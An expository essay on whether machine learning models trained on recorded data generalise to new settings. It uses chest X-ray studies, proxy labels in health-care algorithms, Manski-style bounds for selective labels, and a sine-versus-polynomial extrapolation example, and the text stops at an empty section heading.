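# How far models trained on recorded data generalise to the world

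## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Machine learning builds computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. The examples come from records such as stored images, measurements, case files and text. People then use the fitted program, called a model, on cases not recorded when they built it. The problem of generalisation is how well the model's results carry over to those cases. Statisticians and computer scientists have a mathematical theory of generalisation, but real use often violates the conditions it requires. Critics use this mismatch to argue that a record can establish little, and some also demand that developers explain their models and disclose the data used to build them.

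### One classifier, several hospitals

Chest X-rays are a well-studied case. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a neural network to recognise 14 findings on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US government research hospital. They then ran it on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. The network scored each X-ray for edema (fluid in the lungs), one of the 14 findings, and flagged it if the score passed a threshold the researchers had tuned on NIH data. Among X-rays with edema, the network flagged 42 per cent of fresh NIH images and one of 121 from Stanford.

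The network could still distinguish films with edema from films without it fairly well. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen film with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it (0.5 is no better than chance). For edema at Stanford, it stayed above 0.82. But nearly all the patients with edema now scored below the threshold, so a hospital that had adopted the model with its existing threshold would have missed almost every case.

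The training set is the examples the researchers fit the network to. Each example pairs a film with a label, the answer the network should give. At NIH the labels came from software that picked diagnoses out of radiologists' written reports. A held-out test set is a separate batch of examples that the researchers keep back until the end. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of the same problem, put 70 per cent of the NIH patients in the training set, used 10 per cent to adjust settings and held out 20 per cent. It split the data by patient so that no one's films appeared in more than one set.

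Write $x$ for a film, $y$ for its label, $f$ for a candidate rule that maps films to labels, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The average loss over the $n$ training examples is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, among the rules the network can express, the one with the lowest $\hat R$. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) credits the principle to Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory. What anyone actually wants, though, is a low average loss on new cases:

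$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, the probability distribution over film-label pairs from which the theory assumes the examples are drawn. Test cases drawn from $P$ are in-distribution, and those drawn from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD).

A held-out score estimates $R_P(f)$. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give three conditions that together make the estimate sound: the test data played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there are enough of them. If the first two conditions hold, then by Hoeffding's inequality the error rate measured on 2,000 test films will be within about three percentage points of the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

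The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two ways the i.i.d. condition can fail. If the examples depend on one another, as several films of the same patient do, the average may converge slowly or never. The second failure, which is the one that matters at Stanford, occurs when the new cases come from a different distribution. The average may then still converge, but not to the quantity of interest.

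### Three things people mean by "generalise"

The essay *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* separates three inferences that are all called generalisation. The narrowest is from seen data to held-out data, which i.i.d. theory covers.

The Stanford radiologist needs a model that generalises from training to use, which takes a further assumption. Fernández-Loría (2025) writes in *Causal Inference Isn't Special* that the relationships in the labelled cases must also hold in the unlabelled ones, and that people often have good reason to believe this but can rarely guarantee it. The X-ray evidence on how often the assumption holds is mixed. Zech and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. Their best model, trained on two hospital systems together, fell from an AUROC of 0.931 to 0.815 at a third. Akhtar, Tanveer and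 Arshad (2026) report a larger drop in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. Their tuberculosis classifier scored 0.999 on held-out films from its own dataset and 0.629 on each of two outside collections, though they tried only one training recipe and a better one might transfer better. The network of Chapagai and colleagues did better in Hanoi than where it was trained, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829 on the same ten findings. They attribute this to cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi film.

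The third inference runs from a sample to a claim about a population, such as "this program detects tuberculosis as well as a radiologist does". It depends on which population the test set represents. Akhtar and colleagues tested a ready-made medical model called MedSigLIP on 200 films showing tuberculosis, mixed with 800 from healthy people, and got an AUROC of 0.953. When they replaced the healthy people with 800 patients who had other illnesses, the AUROC fell to 0.647. Both figures are correct, but which one supports the claim depends on which of the two groups resembles the people a clinic sees.

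### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the risk under the new distribution $Q$ as the old risk plus a price for the move:

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

Classical theory bounds the first term. The second depends on which part of the distribution has changed, and shifts are conventionally classified by the part that stays the same. The numbers in the examples below are invented, except for the pneumonia rates.

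Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ from input to label stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 5 per cent of patients under 65 and 20 per cent of older ones. Its error rate is 6.5 per cent at a hospital where 90 per cent of patients are under 65, and 15.5 per cent at one where 30 per cent are, even though its error rate within each age group is the same at both. Covariate shift explains some of the apparent failures at new hospitals. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes four hospitals where a model seemed to do worse than it had on its original patients. When the comparison included only outside patients who resembled the original ones, the results changed, and the gap remained more pronounced at one of the four hospitals.

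Under label shift, the frequency of the labels $P(Y)$ changes, but what each condition looks like on film, $P(X\mid Y)$, does not. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2 per cent of films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent at NIH. If a model caught 90 per cent of pneumonias and correctly cleared 90 per cent of the other films, about 82 per cent of its alarms would be right at the Mount Sinai rate, but only about 10 per cent at the NIH rate.

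Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Suppose doctors at one hospital write "edema" for 80 of every 100 films with a certain haziness, while doctors at another follow a stricter convention and write it for 30. A model that always answers "edema" for such films is wrong on 20 of every 100 at the first hospital and 70 of every 100 at the second.

A real move from one dataset to another combines all of these. Edema was present in 17 per cent of the Stanford films and 2 per cent of the NIH test films. The beam entered from the front, the usual arrangement for patients too ill to stand, in 84 per cent of the Stanford films with a recorded view, compared with 38 per cent at NIH. The Stanford labels were a consensus of radiologists, while NIH's came from software that read reports. Nobody can tell from the one film in 121 how much each difference contributed.

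### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Records omit part of the world they describe.
2. What the records do contain fits many possible worlds.
3. Training picks one of the rules that fit, by criteria other than truth.
4. The conditions of use differ from the recorded conditions.

Therefore, accuracy on held-out records does not guarantee accuracy in use.

The first premise is about the data-generating process, which is everything in the world that produces the data, including the act of recording it. An X-ray file contains pixels and a label, but usually not the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray or the other findings the doctor had in mind.

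For the second premise Zhao gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that no film in a training set comes from an infant. In one possible world a certain shadow beside the heart means disease at every age. In another it means disease in adults and a normal thymus gland in infants. The two worlds produce the same record, so a learner with nothing but the record returns the same rule in both, and in one of them the rule is wrong about infants. More data from adults will not help. (The no-free-lunch theorem is a more sweeping result of this family, about averages over all possible problems.)

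The third premise follows from the formula for empirical risk. If two rules have the same $\hat R$, minimising $\hat R$ cannot choose between them. The choice then depends on other factors, such as the shape of the network, the optimisation method and the random starting point. The resulting preference is the learner's inductive bias. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) adds that a model trained for low average error uses every correlation that reduces the error, whether or not that correlation will continue to hold. X-ray models, for example, can use signs of which hospital took the image.

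The fourth premise is an empirical claim that has to be settled case by case. Sometimes using the model makes the premise true. For example, forecasts of network congestion go wrong once engineers reroute traffic because of them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the premise holds for anything human intelligence produces.

The fourth premise alone is enough to void the guarantee, which covers only draws from $P$. The other three explain why the loss may be large. If the record had fixed the right answer for every possible film, a new mix of patients would do little harm. The case for a large loss therefore depends mainly on the second and third premises, and especially on the phrase "criteria other than truth". A criterion other than truth can still tend to lead to the truth. If the inductive biases of working learners favour rules that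 hold widely, both premises remain true but give much less reason to expect a large loss. The conclusion denies a guarantee but does not predict failure, so the good result in Hanoi does not count against it.

Many people also conclude that models and their training data should be open to inspection, which involves both explainability and transparency. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a model gives particular outputs. Chapagai and colleagues note that international guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists it among six guiding principles. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its training data, tests and limits. Neither requirement follows from the four premises alone. The argument also needs the premise that inspection would reveal which rule the model learned, or what the record left out, and would do so better than testing the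 model on local cases.

### An objection to the word "distribution"

Some theorists think the whole discussion rests on the fiction that data are independent draws from a fixed unknown distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, point out that nobody can verify this, even in principle, because we only ever have finite sets of cases. On this view, the label "out-of-distribution" explains neither failure nor success, because people apply it to both. They call new data out-of-distribution and say the model overfitted when it fails, but credit "transfer learning" when it succeeds on such data.

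Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, go further and deny that true distributions exist in most settings where people apply machine learning. If only three of millions of borrowers share a particular, very favourable profile, and two of them happened to default, few lenders would treat two thirds as the true probability of default for that profile. The next such borrower would change the figure to one half or three quarters. It also depends on whether the analyst chooses a population covering ten years or twenty. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) makes the related argument that the i.i.d. assumption is circular, because it builds in part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

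The objection seems right about the explanatory use of the term. It does less damage to the argument, because the central results can do without a distribution. Let $L(S,f)$ be the average loss of a rule $f$ on a finite set of cases $S$. Raginsky and Recht derive bounds of the form

$$L(S_{\text{out}},f)\le L(S_{\text{in}},f)+\text{dissim}(S_{\text{out}},S_{\text{in}})$$

where the last term measures how unlike the two sets are, and no probability enters. In one case they work out, the model is the one of smallest norm (roughly, the least wiggly) that fits its training data exactly. The dissimilarity is then a product of two factors. One is how much a rule that is zero on all the training inputs can still vary on the new ones. The other is how much the model's squared norm must grow to fit the new labels too. A hospital could in principle compute the first from its unlabelled films. The second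 requires labels, so it has no way round labelling some cases of its own.

Höltgen and Williamson likewise re-derive the classical guarantee for a finite pool of cases. If the training set drawn from the pool is large enough and the class of rules is simple enough, the error on the training cases is close to the error on the rest in the vast majority of possible draws. An NIH training set is not a typical draw from a pool that includes Stanford films, because it contains none of them.

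They also take over an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng which shows how little it takes for a record to mislead. The gap between the average error in a sample of $l$ cases and in the whole population of $N$ has the size

$$|\rho|\cdot\sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}}\cdot\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between a case's being in the sample and the model's erring on it. Take a million patients, 10,000 of them on record, and a model that is wrong about 10 per cent of the million. If the recorded cases are very slightly easier than the others, with a correlation of only −0.01, the error rate on the record comes out near 7 per cent.

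Put this way, the fourth premise compares two collections of cases. People can partly check it before they use a model by looking at how many films in each collection came from bedridden patients, how common edema is, and who wrote the labels. "Distribution shift" is a convenient shorthand for differences between the collections, as long as someone can name them.

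## What a record leaves out

The argument's first premise, that records omit part of the world they describe, is hard to dispute. The harm an omission does depends on how it came about. If a hospital lost a random tenth of its files, a model trained on the rest would be nearly as good as one trained on all of them, but if it lost the files of everyone who died, the model would learn that patients never die. Most real gaps fall between these extremes, and they usually arise from ordinary decisions about whom to examine and what to write down. The cases below come from medicine, welfare, lending and the courts, but text has gaps too, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know.

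### Who gets recorded, and when

Hospital records contain the most data on people who are ill. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted the entries for 10,000 patients who had received an anaesthetic. Anaesthetists grade patients by general health. Patients in grade 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in grade 1. A researcher who keeps only files with enough results to analyse will therefore get an unusually sick group. A sick patient may also have few results on file because another hospital treated them, as Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) point out in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*.

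Recorded dates can also mislead. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that the date on a diabetes diagnosis is the day a doctor made it, not the day the disease began. They also cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. A model trained on records from before and after such a change would pick up an apparent rise in depression, much of it caused by the incentives.

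A total can be wrong even when every entry is accurate. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a fault that Human Rights Watch reported in Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window, whose start depended on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result.

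Billing codes, the labels hospitals use to claim payment, can depend on a patient's treatment as well as their illness. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids used to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Albumin costs more than the alternative, crystalloids, so patients who get albumin are more likely to get a sepsis code as well. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. As a result, coded patients on albumin will do better than coded patients on crystalloids, even if the two fluids work equally well.

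### The hour of a blood test

Agniel and colleagues set out to measure how much of a medical record reflects the hospital's routines and how much reflects the patient's body. They took 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 and checked whether the records showed them as alive three years after that year ended. Their predictors were the results of 272 common laboratory tests and the timing of each order: the hour, the day of the week, and the time since the patient's previous test of the same type.

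For 233 of the 272 medical tests studied, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive, and these included tests such as cholesterol that doctors order at routine check-ups.

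The researchers then compared how well a test's results and its circumstances predicted survival, using patients who had taken the same test twice. They could build models for 210 tests. For 174 of these tests, the results, the circumstances or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. The circumstances predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174 (68 per cent).

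Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4 per cent survived. Patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm survived more often, at 93.0 per cent if the count was low and 91.4 per cent if it was high. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them. They don't enter that worry in the file, but the time of the order indicates it.

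These comparisons don't mean that a good survival model should give more weight to the hour of a blood count than to its result. Agniel and colleagues kept their models deliberately crude, with one type of test in each. When they used one test per patient instead of two, the result was the best single predictor for 106 types of test and the hour for 104. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall over the day, so the hour may predict survival partly for biological reasons.

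A model that uses the hour of an order could score well on held-out patients from the same two hospitals but might do badly elsewhere. Agniel and colleagues say that a survival model built this way might be useful only where they built it. At a hospital that takes blood from every inpatient at 4 am for the morning round, an order at that hour would reveal very little about the patient.

Researchers have also mistaken a pattern in how data was recorded for a pattern in the patients. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of what hospital records can reveal about daily rhythms, describes a study that found a 24-hour cycle in the blood glucose of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body's internal clock. Later work traced at least part of the cycle to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

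### Cost in place of need

A laboratory can count white blood cells, but no instrument counts "risk" or "need". Jacobs and Wallach call such a quantity a construct. Nobody observes it directly. People infer it from things they can observe, by way of assumptions that together make up a measurement model. Even height takes a few assumptions. If $h$ is a person's true height, the $n$th reading from a ruler is

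$$\hat h_n=h+\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches $h$. The heights people give on dating websites break this rule. Both sexes exaggerate, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would give a very precise wrong answer.

A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of what we want to measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of past salary as a proxy for the quality of an employee, which carries existing pay gaps into the measure. Another proxy is a new arrest, which stands in for reoffending in COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Suppose that 10 per cent of the people in each of two districts commit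 a crime, and that the police arrest 60 per cent of the offenders in one district and 30 per cent in the other. The recorded rates are then 6 and 3 per cent. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to offend.

Testing on held-out cases won't expose the mistake, because those cases have the same faulty label. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing the scores with another program's won't expose it either if that program also relies on arrests. They recommend checking reliability and validity, as social scientists already do. A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it behaves as a measure of the intended quality should. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness, and 96 the next year. Teachers rarely change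 that much in a year, so the fault probably lay in the measure.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence of what a bad proxy can do. The researchers studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also knew what the algorithm predicted, which outsiders seldom do. It used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the next year.

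The algorithm worked as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the score that brought automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, because Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including practical barriers to seeing a doctor and lower trust in the health system. They write that, given this difference in spending, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

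A simulation estimated the effect on who got help. It replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those in the top 3 per cent of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5 per cent.

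So the hospital's records already contained a better label, and this harm came less from the limits of the record than from the choice of label. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health, because a condition is usually recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it. However, the researchers found the same kind of gap in measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, so diagnosis habits are unlikely to explain the result.

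The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own dataset of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Milliman, another company that scores health risks, has since investigated its own models for the same bias.

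The formulas that set payments in Medicare Advantage, a US health insurance programme, have the same problem because they also rely on past spending. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a study of more than 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries that tested two corrections. One changed the formula so that payments for certain racial and ethnic groups met a spending target, and the other adjusted the payments after the formula had been applied.

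### Outcomes nobody sees

Sometimes the label is missing altogether. In a hospital's file, a patient who died at home may look like one who stopped coming. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* checked the health records of people with advanced lung cancer against a more complete source of death dates. For patients on one common type of chemotherapy, the records overstated median survival by about half a month. When the researchers simulated a record that captured only 63.4 per cent of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months.

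Lending records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, just as court records don't show whether detained defendants would have returned for trial. In both cases, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 700, of whom 70 (10 per cent) default, and nobody ever learns what the other 300 would have done. What would the default rate have been if the lender had accepted everyone? Write $Y=1$ for a default, $Z=1$ for an accepted applicant and $Z=0$ for a rejected one. Then

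$$P(Y{=}1)=P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}1)\,P(Z{=}1)+P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}0)\,P(Z{=}0)$$

The record contains every term on the right except $P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}0)$, the default rate among the rejected, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate is therefore between $0.10\times0.7=0.07$, if none of them would have defaulted, and $0.07+0.3=0.37$, if all of them would have. There is no reason in the record to prefer one part of that range to another.

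The economist Charles Manski developed the theory of such ranges, called partial identification. The formula above comes from his *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). The width of the range is the share of outcomes that are missing, here 30 per cent. With a million applicants and the same proportions, the range would still be 7 to 37 per cent. More data of the same kind reduces the random error in the 10 per cent and the 70 per cent, but adds no information about the people the lender turned away.

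The same calculation applies to a model's accuracy. If a model wrongly predicts the outcome for 8 per cent of accepted applicants, its error rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 5.6 to 35.6 per cent. A held-out test set of accepted applicants can't narrow this range. Software that fills in the missing outcomes with plausible values can narrow it only if there are grounds to believe the assumptions behind those values. *Inference with imputed data* states more generally that "there is no panacea for missing data".

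Assumptions can narrow the range, but the narrower range is only reliable if they are true. The table lists several assumptions for the loan example and what would make each one false. Some rows need further invented details, which follow the table.

| Added assumption | Default rate had all been accepted | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% | Nothing |
| Rejected applicants would default at least as often as accepted ones | 10% to 37% | The lender chooses worse than chance |
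| The same, but at most three times as often | 10% to 16% | The lender is better at spotting bad risks than the limit allows |
| Two loan officers received applicants at random | 8.8% to 28.8% | One officer gets the harder cases |
| Rejected applicants would default as often as accepted ones with the same job status | 13.3% | The lender saw warning signs that are not in the file |
| Rejected applicants would default as often as accepted ones | 10% | The lender can tell good risks from bad at all |

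For the row about loan officers, suppose that each officer saw 500 people. The lenient one accepted 400, of whom 44 defaulted, so the underlying default rate among all 500 is between 8.8 and 28.8 per cent. The strict one accepted 300, of whom 26 defaulted, which gives a range of 5.2 to 45.2 per cent. If chance alone decided who saw which officer, both groups should have about the same underlying rate, so that rate must lie in both ranges. The assumption of chance assignment is the only one in the table that the record could contradict. If the ranges had not overlapped, the lender would have known that something was wrong with that assumption.

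For the row about job status, suppose that 600 of the accepted applicants had steady jobs and 7 per cent of them defaulted, as did 28 per cent of the other 100. Of the rejected applicants, 100 had steady jobs and 200 did not. Applying the same two rates to them adds 7 and 56 defaults to the 70 on record, which makes 133 in 1,000. Statisticians call the assumption that the same rates apply "missing at random". It is probably popular because it yields a single number, but the recorded data could never show it to be false. Horowitz and Manski (1995) found that, except in special cases, getting a single number requires an untestable assumption. Stronger assumptions also make a result less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

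The assumption that outcomes are missing at random is especially doubtful when a person decided which cases would have a recorded outcome. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), existing methods for selective labels in computer science mostly assume that the recorded facts explain whom the decision-maker chose. If a judge also relied on something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down, the predictions will be inaccurate and the evaluations misleading. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that some applicants are so clearly unsuitable that every expert rejects them, so the record contains no similar accepted applicants whose outcomes could be used to estimate theirs.

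Whether the ranges without assumptions are narrow enough to be useful depends on the decision, though many researchers find them too wide. A lender that could bear a default rate of 40 per cent could accept everyone in the example without assuming anything. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test that can sometimes show, without any assumption about why outcomes are missing, that an institution could improve on its present decision rule. When it does, they construct a single replacement that, whatever the missing outcomes would have been, is more accurate for both of two groups of people and does not widen the gap in how often each group gets a favourable decision.

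When the range is too wide, the remaining option is to collect some of the missing data. If the lender also accepted 100 of the 300 people it would normally reject, and 20 of them defaulted, the range would shrink to between 9 and 29 per cent without any assumptions.

### People have partial records too

One can object that all of this applies equally to people, and that if partial records ruled out knowledge, nobody would know anything. Doctors see only the patients who come to them. Judges never learn what the defendants they jailed would have done on release. Scientists have gaps in their data, and meteorologists work with archives of past weather that are partly reconstructed.

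Incomplete records can't by themselves show that a model must understand the world less well than a person does. But people often have the advantage of knowing how a record came about. A nurse on the ward knows why a doctor ordered a blood test at 4 am, or can ask, while a model has only the information its developers gave it.

Developers can pass some of that knowledge on, and good documentation of a dataset makes this easier. In the Boston study, for 127 of the 210 tests with repeat measurements, a model given both the results and the circumstances of the order, which reflect the hospital's routines, predicted survival better than a model given either alone.

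People do not always use their advantage over a model. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could use patients' records to consider those who fell short of automatic entry to a care programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference is well within chance. Loan officers may have met all 300 rejected applicants and formed firm opinions of them, but they have never seen any of them repay or default, so they need an assumption about them just as much as the model does.

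## Why many different worlds fit the same record

The lender's file in the loan example fitted every default rate from 7 to 37 per cent, because it lacked 300 outcomes. But even a record with no gaps over the range it covers can fit many worlds, since worlds that agree inside that range may differ outside it. That is the argument's second premise. Two processes are observationally equivalent if they produce the same data, exactly or within a stated tolerance, wherever anyone has made observations. (They may still differ once somebody intervenes, which is a separate problem.)

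### A wave and a polynomial

A simple example comes from *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026). The function $\sin x$ is a wave that repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28. Its degree-9 Taylor polynomial is a sum of five terms that follows the wave very closely near zero:

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\frac{x^7}{5040}+\frac{x^9}{362880}$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the wave has height 1 and the polynomial differs from it by at most about 0.007, so on a graph they look like one curve. At $2\pi$ the wave is back at 0 but the polynomial has reached 11.9, and at $3\pi$ the polynomial is about 796.

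To define the tolerance, let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two candidate processes and $P$ the training distribution. The gap between them is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[(g_1(x)-g_2(x))^2\big]}$$

and they are observationally equivalent within any tolerance at least as large as this. Aguilar and colleagues put the gap between the wave and the polynomial at 0.0016. It is smaller than 0.007 because the curves only separate noticeably near the ends of the interval.

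The researchers trained two identical neural networks on exact values of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. One network received $x$ and the other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. They also tried two pretrained models without changing their weights, TabPFN, which predicts from tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The errors below are the average miss as a percentage of the average size of the true value, so a model that always predicted 0 would score 100 per cent. The last column gives the errors the same predictions would have if the polynomial had been the truth.

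| Model | Input | Error inside the interval | Error outside, if the truth is the wave | Error outside, if the truth is the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network | $(\sin x,\cos x)$ | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TabPFN | $(\sin x,\cos x)$ | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | past values only | not given | 8.9% | 99.8% |
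| TimesFM | past values with $(\sin x,\cos x)$ | not given | 1.0% | 99.8% |

### Where the right answer came from

The successful encoding already contains the answer, because a network that receives $\sin x$ as an input only has to copy it to the output. Ordinary least squares, the simplest way to fit a straight line, did this with an error of 0.0 per cent. The pair $(\sin x,\cos x)$ is a point on a circle, and numbers beyond $\pi$ land on parts of the circle that the training data already covered. The researchers knew that the process repeats and built that into the input. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same encoding would have produced an error of 99.8 per cent outside the interval, and nobody could have predicted that from the error of 0.3 per cent inside it.

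TimesFM did fairly well without the encoding, apparently because its pretraining had biased it towards waves. When the researchers gave it values of the polynomial, it continued those as a wave too, with an error of 99.8 per cent. SINDy, a method that searches for short formulas, had the opposite bias when it worked from $x$ alone. It continued the polynomial correctly, but its error on the wave exceeded 9,999 per cent.

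People often have the knowledge needed to choose a good encoding. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass. The relation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Aguilar and colleagues fitted such a line to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth-Sun distance of their stars, and tested it on 481 planets further out. The line's predictions were off by 3.8 per cent, and those of a network given the raw numbers were off by 79.0 per cent. A network given the logarithms was still off by 60.9 per cent, because nothing forced it to continue in a straight line.

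The same approach helped with microscope slides of lymph nodes. A network trained on slides from three hospitals had an AUROC of 0.998 on further slides from those hospitals, but 0.754 on slides from another hospital, where the laboratory stained tissue differently. Because the colour of the dye is not a sign of disease, the researchers tried first converting every image to one set of stain colours, which raised the AUROC at the other hospital to 0.984.

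A slightly wrong encoding can give a lower error inside the training range than the right one, so choosing by that error can select the wrong encoding. In a test on repeating functions of several variables, the researchers set the frequency in the encoding 10 per cent too low. The average error inside the training range was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency. Outside the range, the error rose to 0.258 with the wrong frequency and stayed at 0.008 with the correct one.

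### When more data helps

Real readings contain noise, and with noise the difficulty becomes measurable. Suppose each reading has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose also that someone knows the truth is either $g_1$ or $g_2$ and only has to say which. Any method of choosing has two success rates, one for each possible truth. Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues is that with $n$ readings, the lower of the two is at most

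$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

The proof can be understood geometrically by treating the $n$ readings as a single point in $n$-dimensional space. Each candidate predicts a position for that point, and the two predictions are typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ apart. The best method picks the nearer prediction. It fails when noise moves the point more than halfway towards the wrong one, and this halfway threshold gives the 2 in the formula.

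If the gap is 0.01 and the noise is 0.2, the limit with 100 readings is $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60 per cent, which is little better than chance. With 10,000 readings it is $\Phi(2.5)$, or about 99 per cent. If the gap is zero, the limit is 50 per cent for any number of readings.

More data of the same kind helps if the candidates differ somewhere in the recorded range, though it may take a great deal of data. Halving the gap between the candidates quadruples the number of readings needed. With noise of 0.2, telling the wave from the polynomial 99 times in 100 would take more than 300,000 readings between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Held-out scores have the same limit because they are calculated from the same readings. For the chest shadow that may be harmless in infants, the gap is zero when every film comes from an adult, so more adult films would not help.

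The experiment with the two networks had no noise, so Proposition 1 sets no limit there, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. Exact values near $\pi$ are enough to rule out the degree-9 polynomial. The failure of the network that received $x$ is therefore evidence about which rule a network learns when several fit, the subject of the argument's third premise, and does not show that the record was consistent with both curves. The wave is still not the only candidate, because a function that equals $\sin x$ up to $\pi$ and stays at 0 from then on also fits the noiseless data perfectly.

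### Readings from just past the edge

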